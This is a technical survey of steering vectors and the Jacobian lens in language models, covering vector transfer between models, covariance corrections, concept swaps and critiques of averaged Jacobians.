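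Sinii and colleagues trained a steering vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It had a cosine of 0.37 with the output vector for "To", and it mainly made the model begin its answers with that word. To test whether this resemblance explained the vector's effect, they put "To" at the end of each prompt without steering. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Output alignment therefore explains most of this vector's effect. Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern with the word "Step", although its last-layer vector had a cosine of at most 0.12 with any output vector.

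A vector added at layer 14, in the middle of the Qwen model, reached an average accuracy of 40.0%, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector and 14.3% for the model before training. Sinii and colleagues measured how this vector changed the hidden state in later layers. The cosine similarity between that change and the vector trained separately for each layer was 0.53 at layer 15, 0.23 at layer 17, 0.13 at layer 19, and 0.15 at the last layer, where the trained vector promotes "To".

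Yet vectors added at different layers before the last had similar effects on the last hidden state. The average changes they made to it had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, but only around 0.21 with the change made by the last-layer vector. Later layers thus turn a range of added vectors into roughly the same final change. These vectors improve math scores and don't represent a concept with word pairs, so the figures may not carry over to gender or language.

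### Moving steering vectors between models

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* links output vectors to middle layers through a method called Emb2Emb, which transfers a steering vector from one model to another, even if the models' vectors have different numbers of coordinates.

The method takes 100,000 tokens that both models share and uses least squares to fit a matrix that maps each token's unembedding vector in the first model as closely as possible to its vector in the second. It then applies this matrix to a steering vector from a middle layer of the first model and adds the result in a middle layer of the second.

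Steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 worked in the 8B version in most cases. The tests measured how often the model picked answers that showed behaviors such as sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. Results for the transferred vectors were usually similar to those for the 8B model's own vectors. Vectors transferred between GPT-2 models of different sizes generally reduced toxic text about as much as the receiving model's own vectors did.

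A comes entirely from output vectors, so its success suggests that steering vectors in the middle layers keep some relationship to output space. The words closest to these steering vectors also suggest this. In Llama 3 3B, the steering vector against immediate rewards at layer 26 lay near the output vectors for "wait", "delay" and "future". At layer 14, the vector for immediate rewards lay near those for "straightforward" and "simple", which are more loosely connected to immediate rewards.

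But the experiment uses output vectors only to translate between two sets of coordinates, and never adds one to a middle layer. Such a translation can work even for vectors whose direction is far from that of any word's vector. The published comparisons also leave out two useful controls, a random vector passed through A and a matrix fitted after shuffling the tokens. Without them, we can't tell how much of the effect depends on matching the right words.

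If A converts unembedding vectors, then in theory steering vectors, which are displacements of the hidden state, should also be converted by its inverse transpose rather than by A itself. In the toy model, A turned (u, v) into (u − v, v), which made the gender and language measurements (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector that changes only gender, (1, −1), should become (1, 0), but A turns it into (2, −1), which makes the output more female but also less French.

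The two rules agree if A is a rotation or reflection. If A also scales all directions equally, they differ only in length. This may be roughly the case within a model family, since the cosines between pairs of output vectors correlated strongly across most models of the same family, as they would if one model's table were a rotated copy of another's. A test that measures only the target behavior would also miss side effects like the loss of French in the toy model.

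Wu and colleagues tried to transfer tool vectors between model families and failed. Within a family, vectors may not need translation between models that share an ancestor. Sinii and colleagues moved their trained vectors directly between versions of the same Qwen or Llama model. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 94% as much from the base version's vectors as from its own, though vectors from the math version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse. Such transfers show that further training often preserves useful directions, but not whether those directions line up with the output matrix.

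### The corrected vector

Turner and colleagues used a raw difference between word vectors, and Wu and colleagues used output directions without dividing by the vocabulary's covariance. None of these experiments added the causal inner product's steering vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, in a middle layer.

Wu and colleagues also tried a Fisher direction, which has a similar formula. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of a covariance matrix, but the covariance is that of hidden states for requests that need the same tool, not of unembedding vectors. At Gemma's peak layer, it switched 20 more pairs than the plain mean difference on the original list and 14 more on the renamed one. In the other ten comparisons, the difference ranged from 4 more pairs to 18 fewer. Only two example requests per tool were used, which gave a poor estimate of the covariance, so these mixed results are weak evidence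 about covariance corrections in general.

The theory gives a reason to expect some benefit from adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. Any part of the added vector that reaches the end of the model unchanged is multiplied by the output matrix, and for that part the Cov(γ)⁻¹ correction would keep a change of gender from also changing the language. The final normalization multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned factor, so one would have to divide each coordinate of the corrected vector by the matching factor before adding it. An output direction used to measure a hidden state must instead be multiplied by these factors.

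The theory offers no such reason for the indirect route. Cov(γ) describes how word vectors vary at the output, and a middle layer doesn't read its input through that matrix. A useful experiment would add the raw, corrected and mean-difference vectors for gender, scaled to equal length, around layers 20 to 26 of Gemma 3 4B, where the tool-calling results change most. It would then measure "queen" against "king", as well as unrelated female words and the language of the output.

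The closest existing evidence is discouraging. When Wang and colleagues used the prediction-weighted covariance to steer verb forms from earlier layers, the resulting probabilities fell far short of their targets until the researchers also accounted for the layers between the steered layer and the output.

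## Can an output direction be translated into the coordinates of an earlier layer?

An output direction can be translated approximately into an earlier layer's coordinates by using the derivatives of the layers in between. In the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, output-word vectors translated this way worked better than raw ones, both for reading hidden states and for editing them. But the translation doesn't merge a concept's two directions into one. For example, a translated vector can measure gender at a middle layer, but adding it there can also change the language.

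### Carrying a measurement backward

Suppose we add a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ. The last hidden state then changes by about Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each coordinate of the last hidden state changes with each coordinate at layer ℓ. If we ignore the final normalization, the measurement along an output direction γ̄ changes by

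γ̄·(Jδ) = (Jᵀγ̄)·δ,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Jᵀγ̄ therefore does at layer ℓ what γ̄ does at the output. Its inner product with a small change gives the resulting change in the log-odds, up to a constant factor.

In the toy model, the output directions that measure gender and language are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the layers after ℓ turn a change of (p, q) at layer ℓ into a change of (2q, p) in the last hidden state. The gender measurement then changes by 2q and the language measurement by p + 2q, so the translated directions are (0, 2) for gender and (1, 2) for language. Adding the raw gender direction (1, 0) at layer ℓ would change the last hidden state by (0, 1), which makes the output more French but not more female.

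At a single position, J is the sum of the identity matrix, which comes from the direct route to the output, and a second matrix, which comes from the indirect route. Using γ̄ unchanged in a middle layer, as the logit lens does, amounts to leaving out the second matrix.

### The Jacobian lens

The layers of a real model aren't linear, so J differs from text to text and from word to word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic replaced these many matrices with one average per layer:

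J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

The fraction is the Jacobian of the last hidden state at position t′ with respect to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts because the effects in any single text reflect both the model's general tendency to say a word and how it uses that word in that context. In a sentence about playing cards, for example, strengthening the representation of "queen" in a middle layer might make "king" more likely than "queen" to come next. Such context-specific effects should largely cancel in the average.

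Later positions matter because a model often prepares a word well before writing it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", a model typically retrieves the concept of basketball, although the next word is "plays".

Each word y now has a J-lens vector at each layer:

v_y = J_ℓᵀγ(y).

To read a hidden state h, the Jacobian lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's final normalization, unembedding and softmax, which gives softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh)). The result ranks the words that h would, on average, lead the model to say now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word.

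Hernandez and colleagues had already used averaged Jacobians to approximate relations, such as "plays the instrument", as linear maps. For each relation, they averaged the Jacobian of one representation with respect to another over a few examples. The map for "plays the instrument", applied to a representation of Miles Davis, gives "trumpet". The Jacobian lens uses the same approximation for the path from a hidden state to the output, so it needs only one matrix for all words.

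For a concept with word pairs, the translated direction is a difference between J-lens vectors, since v("queen") − v("king") = J_ℓᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")). Gurnee and colleagues mostly use the vectors of single words, but Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, steer with such differences. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, they edited the vectors for image patches just after the vision layers. Each image showed two copies of the same photo side by side, and they added a difference such as "elephant" minus "dog" to one half. The model then named the new object in that half in 100% of tests, compared with 0.05% without steering. Image patches have no output table of their own, so the Jacobian makes it possible to express a word as a direction there.

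### Steering and swapping

The simplest edit adds a multiple of a J-lens vector to the hidden state:

h ← h + αv_y.

Gurnee and colleagues also swap two concepts. For a source word s and a target word t, they put v_s and v_t side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h and h ← h + V(σ(c) − c).

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, finds the two coefficients that best express h as a mixture of v_s and v_t, and σ swaps them. Suppose that v("king") = (1, 0, 0), v("queen") = (1, 1, 0) and h = (3, 1, 5). Then h = 2v("king") + v("queen") + (0, 0, 5). Swapping the coefficients gives v("king") + 2v("queen") + (0, 0, 5) = (3, 2, 5).

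Replacing "spider" with "ant" in this way changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step like this, the swap made the answer matching the new concept the most likely one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 seems to use "spider" to find the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the vector for "spider" simply resembled the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same layers.

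A single swap of "France" for "China" also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones for China. Success varied greatly with the kind of concept. Swaps between countries gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words did so in none of 48. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps failed mostly where the hidden state had little similarity to the source word's J-lens vector before the swap.

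### Raw and translated vectors compared

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens vectors were nearly orthogonal to the raw unembedding vectors of the same words. The average cosine between the two rose from near zero to around 0.7 between about 38% and 58% of the network's depth, and approached 1 in the last few layers. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of each vector's squared length is orthogonal to the other vector. Where the average cosine was around 0.7, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens seldom ranked the same word first.

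The near-zero cosine in the early layers doesn't show that translation succeeds there. The Jacobian lens's readings in those layers are mostly noise, and its vectors lie close to a space with relatively few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or the averaged Jacobian fails to capture it.

Elsewhere, the translated vectors did better in three kinds of test. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require a model to work out a known intermediate word, such as a planned rhyme or a partial result in arithmetic. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, by a modest margin on two-step factual questions and a larger one on arithmetic, rhymes and translation.

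The second test removed the hidden state's component along the intermediate word's vector. On two-step questions, this changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, with J-lens vectors as with raw unembedding vectors. In the third test, swaps along J-lens vectors produced the intended new answer substantially more often at all three model sizes.

The removal test takes away however much of the hidden state lies along each vector, so the size of the edit varies. Removing J-lens vectors may therefore do more damage partly because more of the hidden state lies along them. The swap test is better evidence because it succeeds only if the model gives a specific new answer, which a large disturbance alone wouldn't produce.

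Murphy and Brostow's experiments also favor the translated vectors, though less directly. They took a word's vector from one language model, mapped it into another model with a matrix fitted on 6,000 other words, and added the result to the second model's hidden states. They then measured how closely the changes in the scores of about 2,500 words matched those caused by the second model's own J-lens vector. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.78 for mapped J-lens vectors and 0.68 for mapped unembedding vectors. At 20 to 33% of the depth, the correlations were about 0.85 and 0.46. This test favors J-lens vectors by design, because it uses the effect of a J-lens vector as the standard, but it does show that the two kinds of vector have very different side effects in early layers.

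### What word vectors leave out

A concept's mean-difference vector contains much more than the matching J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues recorded Sonnet 4.5's hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the difference as a sum of positive multiples of 16 J-lens vectors, chosen for the best fit. This sum accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the difference's variance.

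To find out which part mattered, the researchers asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another member of the category, using equal-sized edits along different vectors. In a second experiment, they used 25 J-lens vectors to split the vectors for the intermediate step of two-step questions in the same way. Together, the J-lens vectors typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance.

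| Vector used for the swap | Naming task: new item among the top five words | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vector of the word | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the mean difference | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coefficients held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder has its effect by causing later layers to restore the concept's J-lens part. When Gurnee and colleagues prevented this by holding the coefficients at their original values, the remainder had little or no effect. So the small J-lens part accounted for most of the effect on naming a concept and reasoning with it in these tasks.

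The 6 to 7% figure alone is weak evidence of how well J-lens vectors fit a concept. The 16 vectors that best fit an arbitrary target, chosen from 100,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, would account for about 6% of its squared length. This chance level would be lower if Claude's hidden states have more than 4,096 dimensions. The better evidence is that an edit along the J-lens part succeeds far more often than an edit of the same size along the remainder.

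The model still uses the remainder, however. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The information that made the model write Spanish evidently didn't depend on the J-lens vector for the word "Spanish".

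Gurnee and colleagues tested only the vectors for language names, such as "Spanish", which represent a tendency to name the language. The unembedding representation of English⇒Spanish comes from word pairs such as "king" and "rey", so it represents a tendency to use Spanish. The vector J_ℓᵀγ̄_W for English⇒Spanish might therefore still make the model switch languages.

These results may be compatible with those on choosing a tool, because J-lens vectors can be far from the raw output vectors in the middle layers. In those layers, mean-difference vectors steered tool choice better than raw output vectors of the same length, and still worked after Wu and colleagues had removed the raw output directions. That removal could have left most of the J-lens part in place. Repeating the tool experiment with the J-lens vectors of the tool names, at the same length as the mean differences, would test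 this directly.

### Measuring and changing at an earlier layer

The vector Jᵀγ̄ is a gradient, which gives the rate at which a measurement changes. Adding it to a hidden state may affect more than one concept. In the toy model, the translated gender direction at layer ℓ is (0, 2). Adding it changes the last hidden state by (4, 0), which raises the log-odds of female over male words and of French over English words by 4 each. Adding (−1, 0.5) instead changes only gender, because the later layers turn it into (1, −1).

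In general, a measuring direction γ̄ at the output becomes Jᵀγ̄ at layer ℓ. For a changing direction λ̄, the corresponding direction δ at layer ℓ has to satisfy Jδ = λ̄, so δ = J⁻¹λ̄ if J is invertible. Jᵀ and J⁻¹ are equal only if J is a rotation or reflection. Even then, the two directions agree at layer ℓ only if γ̄ and λ̄ agree at the output.

The causal inner product gives a formula for converting one into the other. Adding δ at layer ℓ changes the words' scores by amounts whose variance over the vocabulary is δᵀJᵀCov(γ)Jδ. The matrix JᵀCov(γ)J therefore does for layer ℓ what Cov(γ) does for the output, and dividing by it gives

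(JᵀCov(γ)J)⁻¹Jᵀγ̄ = J⁻¹Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ = J⁻¹λ̄.

On a real model, this formula would need some safeguard because an inverse can magnify errors, and the low dimensionality of the J-lens vectors in early layers suggests that J_ℓ shrinks many directions there to almost nothing. The formula also relies on a linear approximation, which may fail for steps large enough to change what the model writes. Still, Wang and colleagues successfully steered verb forms from earlier layers once they accounted for the layers in between, which suggests that similar corrections can work.

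Murphy and Brostow show that J-lens vectors transform the way probes do when the coordinates at layer ℓ change. Adding a J-lens vector to a hidden state is therefore a type mismatch, just as adding a probe is.

The addition seems natural because a step along the gradient raises the word's score faster than any other step of the same Euclidean length. But Euclidean length may be a poor measure of how large a change is. If hidden states typically vary by 100 along one axis and by 1 along another, a step of length 5 is trivial along the first and extreme along the second. A different measure of length would give a different fastest direction. The swap also depends on Euclidean length, because when the two J-lens vectors are equally long, it is the shortest edit that exchanges the hidden state's inner products with them.

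Murphy and Brostow defend the use of ordinary geometry. They point out that the layers of current models normalize the hidden state before using it, dividing it by its ordinary length. Stretching one axis would change that length by different amounts for different hidden states, and the next layer's weights couldn't undo this. If we count the normalization's learned factors as part of those weights, only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave the model's function unchanged. These all preserve angles, so the angles between J-lens vectors are a property of the function the model computes.

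This is a good answer to the objection that the angles are arbitrary, but it doesn't make J-lens vectors suitable for steering. Even with the toy model's coordinates fixed at layer ℓ, the direction that measures gender is still (0, 2) and the direction that changes it is still (−1, 0.5). Murphy and Brostow make the same point in their account of side effects. Adding v_s changes the score of another word t in proportion to v_t·v_s, so steering toward "dog" also raises the score of "puppy". Steering toward one concept will likewise change every concept whose measuring vector isn't perpendicular to the added vector.

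An informal analysis of Google's Gemma-4-31B illustrates why it matters how a change in the output is measured. The goal was to find the directions at each layer with the largest average effect on the output. When the effect was measured by the ordinary length of the change in the last hidden state, the leading directions hardly altered the text the model wrote. The model's final normalization scales some coordinates down about 30 times as much as others, so a large change in those coordinates barely affects the word scores.

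Measuring the change in the scores themselves caused a different problem. In early layers, the leading direction very slightly raised the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which never appeared in the sample of text. The analysis therefore weighted tokens by the model's predicted probabilities, as dual steering does. This study of one model was exploratory and unfinished, but it shows that the "most influential" directions at a layer depend on how one measures influence. The J-lens vector of a given word doesn't depend on that choice if one includes the normalization's factors.

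### Averages that resemble none of their members

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that there is no reason to expect an average Jacobian to behave like the Jacobian of any particular text. For example, a step in some direction might raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 in half of all texts and lower them by 2 in the other half. The average effect would be zero, although the direction matters in every text. In four open language models, they found that the singular values of the average Jacobian, which describe how strongly it stretches different directions, differed clearly from those of individual Jacobians.

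They show that the size of the averaged response to a direction v of length 1 is a product of three numbers:

‖J_ℓv‖ = ρ_c(v) × ρ_τ(v) × a(v).

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the response at individual later positions in individual texts. The other two numbers lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is high if the responses at successive later words point the same way, and the context coherence ρ_c(v) is high if the responses in different texts do. In the example with "queen" and "king", a(v) is large but ρ_c(v) is zero. The Jacobian lens therefore favors directions with a strong and consistent effect, such as one that represents the topic of a document, over those whose effect changes from word to word.

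Ostrow and colleagues tested this on small transformers that they trained to predict symbols produced by three hidden variables. When the variables differed in how long their values lasted, the lens found them in the predicted order in every training run. The predictions also largely held when the variables differed in how fast they rotated through their values, or in how consistently the symbols revealed them. But in the last case, the trained models responded to the least consistent variable far more consistently than the theory predicts. Ostrow and colleagues did not test the theory's ordering of directions in a language model.

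They also prove that a direction favored by the averaged Jacobian can account for any share of the hidden states' variance. The 6 to 7% share in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment is therefore no reason to think that the J-lens part is unimportant.

Gurnee and colleagues can reply that averaging is meant to ignore inconsistent effects, since they want to find what a model is generally disposed to output. This is a reasonable defense of using the lens to read hidden states, but the objection is stronger for steering, because people steer a model in a particular context. A vector that raises "queen" on average could have little effect, or the opposite effect, in a given text. A Jacobian computed for that text would be more accurate there, but this approach would require computing a new vector for each text. The choice between the fixed causal inner product and dual steering involves the same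 tradeoff.

### Better coordinates or later words?

Nanda, who wrote his review at Anthropic's request, considers the J-lens vectors a useful approximation to the directions a model actually uses. He expects errors in the approximation to matter more for editing than for reading. Removing a J-lens vector from a hidden state removes only part of the concept, and compensating with a stronger edit also magnifies the effect of the part of the vector unrelated to the concept.

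Nanda also questions where the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from. Gurnee and colleagues tested versions that count only the effect on the current position's output, which is what the logit lens is meant to predict. According to Nanda, these versions did only mildly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain came from including effects on later words. Gurnee and colleagues told him that the restricted versions still looked better in earlier layers when they inspected the readings. Nanda suggests the tests may not have shown this because the intermediate words often remain present in later layers, where the logit lens works well.

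J-lens vectors differ from raw vectors in two ways. They use the derivatives of the later layers in place of the identity matrix, and they take into account all the words that follow instead of only the next one. If the second difference produced most of the improvement, raw vectors may do badly in the tests more because they are limited to the next word than because they are in the wrong coordinates. Comparing raw vectors with current-position J-lens vectors, layer by layer and at equal length, would measure the effect of the coordinates alone.

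Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 passages to compute the average. Gurnee and colleagues had found that 10 passages were enough to beat the logit lens. The Qwen results differed in part on two-step questions, where for some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word. One would expect this if "France" and "Paris" shared a general French direction and the model took no separate step from one to the other.

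An informal attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens results on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium reported a failure. The logit lens ranked the model's own next word higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also better at predicting the next five words. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Ignoring the first 32 positions of each passage, where GPT-2's hidden states are unusual, improved the Jacobian lens's median rank for the correct word in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did much better.

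Much of this result agrees with the original paper. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens also predicts Sonnet 4.5's next word worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They designed the lens to reveal words the model is using internally, which often differ from the next word, so they don't consider this a defect. The replication didn't test intermediate words, steering or swaps. Its result for later words is harder to dismiss, since the Jacobian lens explicitly includes them. Still, the larger of the two models had only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

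Some of the weakness in early layers may come from errors that build up when computing derivatives backward through many layers. *U-Space* (2026) describes the R-lens, a variant by Blank and colleagues that modifies this computation to limit the errors and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers.

### Concepts that need more than one token

Only single tokens have J-lens vectors. When "photosynthesis" is an unstated intermediate step in answering a question, the lens can at best show the fragment "phot". Nanda notes that some models represent each digit of a number as a separate token, so 22 has no J-lens vector even if the model has a direction for it.

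Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for such words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally continue. They averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages to get μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all passages, and λ is a small number that stabilizes the inverse. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. On two-step questions, the J-lens did much worse as the intermediate word got longer, while the template lens did about equally well for words of one to four tokens.

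The template lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step, because it depends on correlations rather than derivatives. It also takes a few hundred runs of the model for each word. At the last layer, its ten highest-ranked words included the model's actual next word only 67% of the time.

The formula for t_w connects the two kinds of direction inside the network. The mean difference, μ_w − μ, is a displacement between hidden states, and multiplying it by the inverse covariance gives a vector for measuring hidden states. If hidden states were normally distributed, then by Stein's lemma this vector would be roughly parallel to the average gradient of the word's probability, which is close to a J-lens vector. Multiplying a J-lens vector by Σ would then give something close to the mean difference. This multiplication stretches the vector along the directions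 in which hidden states vary most, which may be one reason so little of a mean difference lies along J-lens vectors.

Ostrow and colleagues object to this use of Stein's lemma because real hidden states can be far from normally distributed, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues treat the lemma only as motivation. When they steer with the template lens, they add t_w, the vector used for measuring, rather than μ_w − μ, which describes a change.
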